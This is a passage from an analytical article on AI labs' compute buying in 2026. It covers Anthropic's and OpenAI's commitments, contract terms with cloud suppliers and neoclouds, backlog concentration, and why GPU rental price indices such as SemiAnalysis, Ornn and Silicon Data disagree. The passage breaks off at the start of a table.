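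Patel's better objection was that the geniuses wouldn't have to wait for customers, since they could work on AI research. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns. If a lab raises research's share of its compute from 50% to 70%, it has 1.4 times as much compute for research, but this improves the model only a little. Whether he is right depends on how much useful work AI researchers can find for extra chips, and the evidence on that has changed since February.

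In the interview, Amodei also asked whether there was much more to gain from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. Patel said there was if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei accepted that there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. A lab in an arms race would have matched the purchase. However, Amodei also said that companies will compete to increase their research budgets, and that Anthropic was buying about as much compute as the biggest players.

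He had an obvious interest in calling this prudence. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI (about 1.2 million H100e against 1.7 million at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates), and it had just raised $30 billion from investors who would want to hear that it was careful. He also said some other companies seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet".

### OpenAI's bigger bet

OpenAI committed earlier and on a larger scale. Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'* quotes the company's explanation that compute requires commitments years in advance, and that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind. OpenAI said it managed the risk by renting instead of owning and by keeping its contracts flexible.

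Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified on 5 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from about $30 million in 2017. Epoch AI puts this at roughly three times the 2025 budget. It is the best single figure for OpenAI's compute spending, and more trustworthy than one from a fundraising pitch because Brockman gave it in court. But it was a forecast, and a huge compute bill helps OpenAI explain to the court why it needed investors' money.

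The number is also plausible given OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts, and if it ends 2026 with about six, it will average around four over the year. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 to $15 billion a year, so four would cost $40 to $60 billion.

A less certain, longer-range figure comes from an unnamed source, who told Reuters in February that OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to The Standard's *OpenAI projects US50 billion spending on computing power this year*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. For revenue from 2026 to 2030 to total $600 billion, it would have to grow by about 86% a year, and compute would take all of it. That would be demanding for most companies, but OpenAI's revenue was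 growing three- to fourfold a year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so the plan looks reckless only if one expects that growth to slow sharply and soon.

In March 2026 Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed OpenAI's trouble securing compute in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He said that suppliers refused to sign with OpenAI for about four months because it didn't have the money, and that shares in its suppliers Oracle and CoreWeave fell. Then OpenAI raised $110 billion and the suppliers came back.

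Dylan Patel thought Anthropic had made the worse mistake. The company was adding about $6 billion of annualised revenue a month, so it might add $60 billion over the next ten months. At its reported profit margins, serving the added customers would take about $40 billion of compute a year, or four gigawatts at $10 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic then had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts, so it would need well over five by the end of the year even if its research used no more compute.

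Buying compute at the last minute would mean worse suppliers and higher prices. Dylan Patel had seen AI labs pay up to $2.40 an hour to reserve H100s for two or three years, when the chips cost their owners about $1.40 an hour to buy and run over five years. Anthropic could also find capacity by letting Amazon, Google or Microsoft sell its models on their own chips in exchange for a share of the revenue.

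Yet Dylan Patel also expected Anthropic to reach five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026, with OpenAI only a little ahead. If he was right, Anthropic's caution would cost it money and reduce quality somewhat, but it would not lose much capacity. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, earns money from interest in the chip industry, so he has a reason to stress shortages, but no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI's approach to Anthropic's.

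### What happened to Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue grew faster than even the tenfold yearly trend. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion in April, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. The company put the figure at $47 billion in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Tenfold yearly growth would have taken it to about $24 billion by the end of that month. Amodei had guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat during the year.

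Audited figures are harder to find than run rates, which companies announce when they choose. But in October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, where false statements carry legal penalties. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter. That is equivalent to about $46 billion a year, which fits the May figure well. Anthropic had told investors to expect $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, of $559 million, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse.

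Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in that quarter, or 48% of revenue, compared with 67% in Amodei's simplified example. By his reasoning, the low share and the company's first profit are signs that it had ordered too little compute.

The decision may not have been wrong when he made it. Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in five months, and hardly anyone could have planned for that. The company did find more capacity, although late, agreeing between May and October to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. This outcome fits the newsvendor rule, under which a cautious buyer misses some sales and pays more to serve the rest when demand turns out high, but survives.

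By October the caution was less visible. Anthropic had committed to spend between $542 and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, about twelve times its annualised second-quarter revenue. Much of that capacity had not arrived. On 30 June, Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had yet to begin, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, emphasised the mismatch between these commitments and customers who can leave at any time. Anthropic warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable once the compute bills came due.

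So the bankruptcy argument applies to Anthropic more strongly in late 2026 than it did when Amodei made it. The best explanation is that he raised his forecast, with good reason, because revenue growth exceeded the tenfold trend when he had expected it to fall short. Fear of falling behind OpenAI could also have led him to raise it, and the spending totals are consistent with either motive.

### How labs behave when they run short

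In spring 2026 both companies were short of compute. The Wall Street Journal found that Anthropic's service for developers was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, which amounts to nearly 23 hours of downtime. A cloud service that meets the usual 99.99% standard would be down for about 13 minutes over the same period. The founder of Retool, a software company, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of the outages. In late March Anthropic changed its usage limits and temporarily doubled them at quiet times of day to spread the load.

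OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, told the Journal that she spent much of her time looking for capacity available soon, and that OpenAI was shelving projects because it didn't have the resources. Traffic through its developer service rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion at the end of March. In April, OpenAI began charging businesses for its coding tool by the token instead of by the message.

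Turning customers away and closing a product are better evidence of a shortage than anything the executives said, because both cost money. Friar had a reason to talk up demand, since suppliers and investors had doubted whether OpenAI could fill the capacity it had ordered. But there are other explanations for these actions too. Sora may have been too expensive for what it earned, and limits on heavy users partly correct subscriptions that had become underpriced once people began running agents all day.

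OpenAI was short of compute despite its early commitments. Signing early helps only if the capacity arrives in time, and Dylan Patel said that several suppliers' data centres were running late.

Labs could also have ended the shortage by raising prices until demand fell. They mostly chose limits and outages instead, which suggests that they wanted to keep customers for later. The Decoder called higher prices a risk for companies fighting over users. This competition for market share gives each lab a reason to hold some spare capacity, because a rival with capacity can pick up its customers. It falls short of an arms race because the extra capacity would meet real demand.

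### Researchers' own use of AI

Researchers' use of coding agents is another source of demand, and it barely existed when labs were planning their 2026 capacity. At the start of the year, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of these agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work in the research organisation.

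Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the median had reached $2,400 a day, and the heaviest users $23,000, by the time of OpenAI's follow-up post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Emberson fitted a trend to the data and found that use was doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

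At $2,400 each per working day, a thousand researchers would use about $600 million worth of compute a year, a small part of a $50 billion budget. After five more monthly doublings, they would use about $19 billion worth a year. The compute costs OpenAI less than the list price, and this growth can't last long because it would soon use up the company's chips. But a planner who was off by a few months about when the growth would end would get a large part of the budget wrong.

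Agents also make ordinary experiments more valuable, because they produce more ideas and code to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple model, proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If agents make researchers four times as productive, progress with the same chips rises by a factor of 2.1, and so does the value of each extra chip. If the lab then quadruples its research compute, progress reaches four times its original level, and an extra chip is worth what it was at the start. A lab that had the right amount of research compute before would therefore want four times as much, provided chip prices and the value of progress stay the same. The exponents are rough guesses, but Tadepalli argues the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

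Amodei was describing the diminishing returns a lab gets when it adds chips and little else changes. If the supply of AI researchers grows along with the chips, returns fall much more slowly, which weakens his point.

According to OpenAI's September post, the company restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to them for one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers had other experiments waiting. The post doesn't show how valuable those experiments were, so it isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI had more compute than it needed.

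## What the labs have reserved, and on what terms

Anthropic's amended prospectus is the best evidence of what a lab has promised its suppliers, because it reports what the company is contractually bound to pay, while executives' forecasts can change. The version of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $542 to $567 billion that newspapers reported in October came from the first version, which left this total blank.

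Only $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the 12 months after 30 September, about one year's revenue at the third-quarter pace of $17 billion a quarter. The company also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). About $381 billion more falls due from the end of those 12 months to the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. Compute and infrastructure took 58% of revenue in the third quarter. To cover $117 billion a year at that share, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, three times its current pace. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, so tripling in a few years is plausible. The other half of the total falls due between 2031 and 2045.

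Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Under the newsvendor rule, ordering only that much makes sense if an unused gigawatt costs nine times as much as a gigawatt of unmet demand. He probably meant only that Anthropic should still be able to pay its bills if growth is that low.

### The market by length of contract

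*The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) divides the rental market by contract length, or tenor. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and sometimes arranges deals, so it sees unpublished prices but also earns money when the market is busy.

Rentals of less than three months include on-demand and spot capacity. Much of this is what cloud companies have left after filling their longer contracts, although a few companies, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in it. Sellers rarely change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, chips sell out before the price jumps. The share of chips in use is therefore a better guide to demand in this market than the price.

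AI start-ups, smaller labs and other companies use contracts of three months to three years. The biggest buyers also use one-year contracts for their overflow demand, and SemiAnalysis considers the price of one-year contracts the most sensitive sign of a tightening market.

The frontier labs dominate deals of four to five years. A typical deal covers 50 or 100 megawatts or more, and 50 megawatts is enough to run about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The labs have the engineers to run the machines themselves, so they usually rent them without added software and have a say in the network and storage. A neocloud can fill a whole site with one such customer instead of dozens of small ones.

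Before late 2025, neoclouds had spare machines and undercut each other to fill them. By spring 2026 they could choose their customers, insist on longer contracts and pick start and end dates that suited them. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

The labs also rent computing capacity outside their long contracts. While they waited for their large clusters to open, they took shorter rentals and renewed those for the H100s and H200s they were already using. Those older chips would otherwise have gone back on sale to smaller customers.

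### Who pays when plans change

Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are take-or-pay, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Each sets a minimum spend, and Anthropic must pay Amazon or Google for any shortfall, with some exceptions. If it had spent only $90 billion of its $110 billion minimum with Amazon when the contract ended, it would owe the other $20 billion. Anthropic can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

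Suppliers bear most of the financial loss from delays because they are paid only as capacity opens. Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. This protects Anthropic financially but doesn't help it serve customers in the meantime. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late.

Many contracts also require the customer to prepay part of the price. SemiAnalysis reported that smaller labs were agreeing to prepay more than 20% on contracts of over four years, which used to be unusual. Microsoft paid IREN, a neocloud, 20% of a five-year, $9.7 billion contract up front, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), the data provider SEC-API.io's review of 42 companies' filings and earnings calls. The prepayment works like a $1.9 billion loan from Microsoft that IREN can spend on chips.

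A lab that hasn't reserved enough pays for it in another way. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic used $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half its compute bill. The company told investors that this cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It didn't say how much more. If the premium was 50%, longer contracts would have saved it about $1.7 billion in three months. (The compute didn't cause the quarter's loss on its own. Without $2 billion of charges for a donation programme, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion.)

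### How a contract pays for a data centre

Neoclouds need long contracts because they build with borrowed money. Suppose a neocloud wants to build a $1 billion cluster, and a lab agrees to pay $350 million a year for five years. Running the cluster costs $70 million a year, which leaves $280 million. A cautious lender might want that cash to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments, so the payments can be up to $215 million a year. At 8% interest, that would repay a loan of about $860 million over the five years.

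Without the contract, the lender has to guess what the chips will rent for. If it assumes rents fall by 30% a year, the same rule allows a loan of only about $410 million, and the neocloud has to find $590 million of its own instead of $140 million. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a neocloud may prefer a five-year deal with a lab even when short rentals pay more per hour.

The lender still has to believe that the lab will survive long enough to pay. A hyperscaler can backstop the deal by signing the contract with the neocloud and reselling the compute to the lab, so that the neocloud's lender depends on the credit of a company like Microsoft. The hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue in return for taking the risk that the lab fails.

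TeraWulf, a data centre landlord, has leased 401 megawatts to Anthropic for 20 years for about $19 billion, or $2.37 million per megawatt a year. Amazon pays other landlords about $1.22 million per megawatt a year. On 401 megawatts, the difference is $460 million a year. This suggests how much a tenant's credit affects its rent, but the leases also differ in length and possibly in what they include, so credit may not explain all of the difference.

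Relying on loans also makes the buildout fragile. In August, neoclouds had $45 to $50 billion in cash and available credit but had contracted for $165 to $175 billion of construction. CoreWeave's borrowing cost rose within five months from 2.25 to 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate, which adds $32.5 million a year in interest on every $1 billion borrowed.

Some suppliers lend to the lab itself. Broadcom will provide up to $42 billion to cover Anthropic's rent on chips, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so a dollar of rent deferred for five years becomes $1.54. Google has offered up to $20 billion of further financing if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions, and Amazon up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity.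 If Anthropic's growth stalled, it could lose access to some of this money just when it needed it to pay the same companies.

### The main commitments

Anthropic's terms below come from its prospectus. OpenAI's terms come mostly from announcements by OpenAI and its partners between March 2025 and February 2026, and some may have changed since.

| Lab | Partner | Size | Start | Length | Firm or conditional |
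|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 | To July 2033 | Firm minimum |
| Anthropic | Google and others (TPUs) | $125 to $150 billion | 2028 | Deliveries to 2031 | Conditional on delivery, price and deployment |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 | To April 2036 | Firm minimum |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 | To mid-2033 | Firm, except for undelivered capacity |
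| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 | To 2029 | Either side can cancel from early 2027 |
| Anthropic | Data centre partners (leases) | $125.2 billion | Signed from about September 2026 | Five years | Firm, as far as the filing shows |
| Anthropic | CoreWeave | Unpublished | Signed April 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| OpenAI | Oracle | Over $300 billion, 4.5 gigawatts | 2027 | About five years | Contract, exit terms unpublished |
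| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Signed October 2025 | Unpublished | Contract, exit terms unpublished |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, then $100 billion more | November 2025 and February 2026 | Seven and eight years | Contract, exit terms unpublished |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Signed in 2025 | To 2031 | Contract, exit terms unpublished |
| OpenAI | AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | Late 2026 | Several years | In stages, beginning with 1 gigawatt |
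| OpenAI | Google | Unpublished | Signed in 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The $125.2 billion of leases are part of a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reported that its partners provide the land, power and buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the compute. Anthropic wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and could put their own needs first in a shortage.

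The OpenAI contracts with a dollar value add up to about $710 billion. In August 2026, *AI infrastructure supply and demand* put OpenAI's commitments through 2030 at about $750 billion. The $710 billion includes some Amazon spending after 2030, so OpenAI has probably signed other contracts too.

### Announced gigawatts

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced plans for 10 gigawatts with Nvidia, 10 with Broadcom and 6 with AMD, on top of the 4.5 with Oracle. Adding the four deals together can count the same gigawatt twice, because the first three are for chips and the Oracle deal is for data centres that could house those chips. The sum is 30.5 gigawatts, compared with the 1.9 OpenAI had at the end of that year.

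The deals also bind the companies to different degrees. The Nvidia announcement was a letter of intent, and two months later Nvidia told its shareholders that it might never sign a final agreement. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but within months the reported plan was $600 billion through 2030. This suggests that the larger figure included a lot that OpenAI could still drop, although the two cover different periods, so OpenAI didn't necessarily cut its plans by half.

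Even a binding contract may be for a data centre that nobody has built yet. CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts running in August and 4.2 gigawatts under contract. Applied Digital, which leases buildings to CoreWeave and others, had 175 megawatts running and 1,410 megawatts under contract. Announced capacity therefore has to be contracted and built before a lab can use it.

### The Colossus 1 rental

Few contracts show their price as plainly as the one between Anthropic and SpaceX. SpaceX's own prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted, gives the payment as $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e. A year has 8,760 hours, so the implied price is

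$15 billion / (300,000 × 8,760) = $5.71 per H100e-hour.

The $5.71 figure is an upper bound, because the payment also covers part of a second site, Colossus 2. The original deal covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips at the two sites, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report. If 100,000 of those were Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100 and H200) in Colossus 2, at about 2.5 H100e each, the total would be 550,000 H100e and the price $3.11. That split is a guess, but it shows that the true price could be well below $5.71. Even $3.11 is well above the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis gave for a one-year H100 contract in March, so Anthropic probably paid extra for a large cluster that was available immediately.

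SpaceX also had a reason to rent out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cited a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, and rented Anthropic only part of that site. So the deal doesn't prove that SpaceX would rent a competitor the compute it most wanted for itself.

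The companies have since expanded the arrangement, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once the last capacity arrives in December 2026, which is the basis of the $120.5 billion headline figure. But the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, and after that either can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic leaves as soon as it can, it will owe at most about $22 billion for December through June, less than a fifth of the headline figure. Because SpaceX can also leave, Anthropic can't count on this capacity for 2028.

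### What a supplier's backlog shows

A cloud company's backlog is the money customers have contracted to pay for services it hasn't yet delivered. In mid-2026, Microsoft reported a backlog of $678 billion, Oracle $638 billion, Google $519.5 billion and Amazon $496 billion, for a total of $2.33 trillion. Accounting rules generally exclude contracts that a customer can cancel without a heavy penalty, so a backlog is much better evidence of demand than announcements are.

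Backlog figures give little indication of when the revenue will arrive. Oracle expected only 12% of its backlog, about $77 billion, to become revenue within a year. Backlog figures may not identify customers either. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic's biggest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of a total, while the smaller original SpaceX deal had its own entry.

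Adding up several companies' backlogs can count one customer's demand more than once. Suppose a lab agrees to pay Microsoft $100 for compute, Microsoft rents the chips from a neocloud for $80, and the neocloud pays a landlord $15 for the building. The three backlogs add up to $195, although the lab will pay only $100. Such arrangements are common. Microsoft rents from IREN, and Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under an agreement that runs to June 2029, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026).

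The big backlogs also depend on very few customers. If OpenAI's contract with Oracle is still worth $300 billion, it makes up nearly half of Oracle's total. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog. Anthropic's minimum is about 19% of the $578 billion that Amazon reported for the end of September. At face value, the amounts in the table for OpenAI and Anthropic make up about 40% of the four companies' combined backlogs. This figure is rough because the dates don't match exactly and the suppliers have already delivered some of the capacity. If either lab failed, several suppliers would lose a large part of their expected revenue at once.

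Neoclouds also depend on a few customers. Three customers provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue, and Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's in the third quarter. Their landlords can be even more exposed. In March, CoreWeave moved its leases with its landlord Applied Digital into a separate subsidiary, with a $50 million letter of credit backing the leases. Applied Digital's total backlog is about $36 billion.

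### Hoarding in spring, spare chips in autumn

In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand users were keeping their machines despite price rises, since they might not get them back. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and a few signed for four more years. CoreWeave later signed a contract running into 2029 for a chip from 2020.

Some of this was probably hoarding. Keeping a machine for fear of losing it is close to the order padding of the rationing game. But renewing a contract for an old chip at its old price also makes sense when a new chip is unavailable for months. Some customers split up their clusters and sublet the parts, which put capacity back on the market. Sellers also held back capacity. Nebius's chief executive said in August that the company could sell all its 2027 capacity on current terms but was choosing not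 to.

SpaceX may be the largest example. Nomura, a Japanese bank, estimated that SpaceX has been Nvidia's biggest customer since mid-2026 and will receive 20 to 40% of the 72-chip racks that Nvidia ships in 2027. 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？*, a Chinese business report, described this as stockpiling far beyond SpaceX's own needs. But SpaceX is looking for tenants, so the purchases look more like a bet on high rents than an attempt to keep chips from rivals.

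The first sign of the opposite problem came in late November, when SemiAnalysis told its institutional clients that Anthropic would not renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX. The press reports are all based on this client note. The fullest is an article by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, which SpaceX资讯 (2026) reposted as *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. SpaceX was already offering the chips to others for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, below the going rate of $6.53 reported by Ornn, the compute trading platform. SpaceX had also cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, about what its largest customers pay.

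Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, disputed the story. Earlier in November, Anthropic executives had told stock analysts that the SpaceX rental would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the capacity back, and later said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) treated the note as a market rumour. Both sides have a reason to slant their accounts, since Musk has chips to rent out and Anthropic may be negotiating a lower price.

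If the note is right, the returned chips are a small part of the deal. At $5 an hour, 50,000 H200s would cost $2.2 billion a year, about 6% of what Anthropic will be paying SpaceX from December. Anthropic's capacity from Microsoft began to arrive in November, and its long contracts are cheaper than its short ones. Giving up older chips on a short rental while signing hundreds of billions of dollars of longer commitments suggests that Anthropic is replacing expensive capacity, not that it has too much. It also means Anthropic is not holding every chip it can to keep them from rivals, because SpaceX can now rent the cluster to anyone.

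The price cut is stronger evidence of slack. Small customers had been paying far more than large ones because they couldn't find chips anywhere else, and that premium has nearly disappeared at SpaceX. But SpaceX has an unusually strong reason to cut prices, because it expects to open a lot of capacity in 2027 and its existing rentals are short. SemiAnalysis assumed a rent of about $12 an hour for GB300s, still expected new Blackwell data centres to make good returns, and did not conclude that the market had peaked.

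Data on customers' spending are mixed. Ramp, which handles expenses for tens of thousands of American companies, found that its customers' spending on AI tokens rose 42% in July but only 1.5% over August and September combined. In the week to 15 November, spending was 12% higher than a month earlier. The companies used 27% more tokens, but the average price fell 11%. The figures exclude consumers and the labs' own researchers. Lenders have become more cautious. CoreWeave's bonds fell to a record low in November, and the finance arm of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a server maker, said it doesn't lend to specialised AI cloud start-ups.

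## How GPU rental indices are built and why they disagree

In late November, SpaceX offered H200s at about $5 per GPU-hour. That was below Ornn's $6.53 but above the median advertised price of $4.61 that *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) had reported three weeks earlier. The market may have moved in those three weeks, but the two indices would probably have differed on the same day too, because Ornn uses completed rentals and Sarı collects advertised prices.

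### What goes into each index

SemiAnalysis builds its one-year H100 index from its monthly survey of buyers and sellers, and publishes the range of the middle half of the prices. For March 2026 that range was $2.00 to $2.70 an hour, and the $2.35 it usually quotes is the midpoint. SemiAnalysis assumes that the customer pays 25% in advance. If that money covers the last three months of the contract and could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, paying early adds about 2%, or five cents an hour, to the customer's cost.

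A survey can capture unpublished prices, but its accuracy depends on who answers and how candid they are. A monthly survey can also be well out of date, because prices can move quickly. The one-year price rose by 15 to 20% within a few weeks in February 2026.

SemiAnalysis updates its newer index every hour. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, it collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, reduces each company's prices to one figure per hour, and averages those figures, giving hyperscalers more weight. It rejects any price that jumps implausibly far. If a source misses an hour, the index uses that source's last price for a limited time. For the H100, it also includes survey data.

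The two indices come from the same company and cover the same chip, yet they gave opposite impressions of the winter of 2025–26:

| H100, price per GPU-hour | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly composite | $2.84 | $2.80 |
| On-demand | $2.20 to $3.00 | Sold out |
| One-year contract | $1.45 to $1.95 | $2.00 to $2.70 |

The midpoint of the contract range rose 38% while the composite fell 1%. At $2.80, the composite can't rely much on hyperscalers' list prices, some of which are above $11. SemiAnalysis prefers sources whose prices move, so it probably uses hyperscalers' spot prices. Using spot prices doesn't explain why the composite stayed flat during a rush for chips. The composite's filters dampen sudden jumps, but they shouldn't hide a five-month trend.

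Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index in May 2025, using 3.5 million prices from rental platforms. It adjusts the prices of different H100 machines to a common standard before combining them, and keeps neoclouds and hyperscalers in separate series.

Ornn's index uses only transactions, according to ICE, the exchange operator that plans to base futures on it. The Next Web's *ICE plans compute futures contracts* describes the transactions as live spot trades. The index's main attraction is that unaccepted offers don't affect it, but a few rentals may determine the price on a day with little trading.

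This may be why Ornn's figures swing more. Tunguz, a venture investor, reported that Ornn's price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in the six weeks from early March 2026, or about 66% every four weeks at a steady pace. Silicon Data's B200 price rose 24% in March, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unsigned web page that favours Silicon Data. The same page describes a late-May chart in which the two companies' H100 indices followed very different paths but ended within a cent of each other, at about $2.64, so agreement on one day is weak evidence that two indices measure the same thing.

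Sarı's tracker records the advertised prices of 75 providers. It takes each provider's median price for the month and then the median across providers, so a tiny neocloud counts as much as Amazon. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method from a London index company, leaves out hyperscalers. It gives every listing from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces the same weight, but caps each provider at 25% of the total.

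| Index | Prices used | Rental length | Updated | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis survey | Answers from buyers and sellers | One year | Monthly | Free for this contract, while subscribers pay for other chips and lengths |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Collected prices, plus the survey for the H100 | Mixed | Hourly | Free to view, while institutions pay for the underlying data |
| Silicon Data | Prices from rental platforms | By the hour | Daily | Data customers and investors |
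| Ornn | Completed rentals | Spot | In real time | Data customers |
| Sarı | Advertised prices | On-demand, spot and reserved, kept separate | Weekly | Free summary, with paid access to more detail |
| CF Benchmarks (draft) | Advertised prices | On-demand | Hourly | Companies that license the index |

### One week in October

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures of the H100's rental price in the same week. An index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October, while the median advertised rate for 12 to 18 October was 29% higher, at $3.53.

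The transaction index gives more weight to bigger rentals, while the advertised median counts nearly every seller equally because it came from 36 listings by 34 providers. This difference alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose one large neocloud rents out 1,000 chips at $2.60 each, and ten small ones rent out 20 chips each at $3.50. The average price weighted by volume is $2.75, and the median advertised price is $3.50. The average is closer to what a typical chip earned, and the median is closer to what a typical seller would have quoted a new customer.

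EconoTimes doesn't name either index. The transaction index resembles Ornn's, but it had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it must have been about $2.62 in mid-September. Ornn's H100 price was $3.28 early that month. Either Ornn's index fell by a fifth in about two weeks or EconoTimes was citing a different index.

Mixing indices can therefore create an apparent trend. Comparing Ornn's September price of $3.28 with October's $2.74 would show a fall of 16%, while comparing it with $3.53 would show a rise of 8%.

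### Why the same chip can cost $1.38 or $12.29

In July 2026 H100 rental prices ranged from $1.38 an hour at the cheapest marketplaces and small clouds to $12.29 at hyperscalers, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Google's list price for a machine with eight H100s was $88.49 an hour, or $11.06 per chip.

Hyperscalers sell the chip along with uptime guarantees, security certifications, storage, networking and data centres around the world, according to Pulse, a small price tracker. A bank that keeps its records at Amazon may be willing to pay several times as much to run its AI there too. A marketplace machine may belong to a small operator and have a slow network connection, which is fine for a researcher who can restart an interrupted job.

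Big customers usually negotiate discounts from hyperscalers' list prices, while marketplace sellers have to compete on the price they advertise. The gap between the prices customers pay is therefore probably much smaller than the gap between list prices. Some of the gap also comes from hardware, because the name "H100" covers both a plug-in card and a faster server module. Sarı's tracker combines the two, and the CF Benchmarks draft uses only the server module.

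These differences matter a lot when an index averages all sellers together. Ten neoclouds at $3 and one hyperscaler at $11 have a mean price of $3.73 and a median of $3. Pulse avoids this problem by never combining the two groups, and Silicon Data avoids it by using separate series.

### When the average moves and no seller changes a price

Suppose five sellers list ten H100s on Monday. By Friday customers have rented five of them, mostly the cheap ones.

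| Seller | Price per GPU-hour | Chips listed on Monday | Chips listed on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
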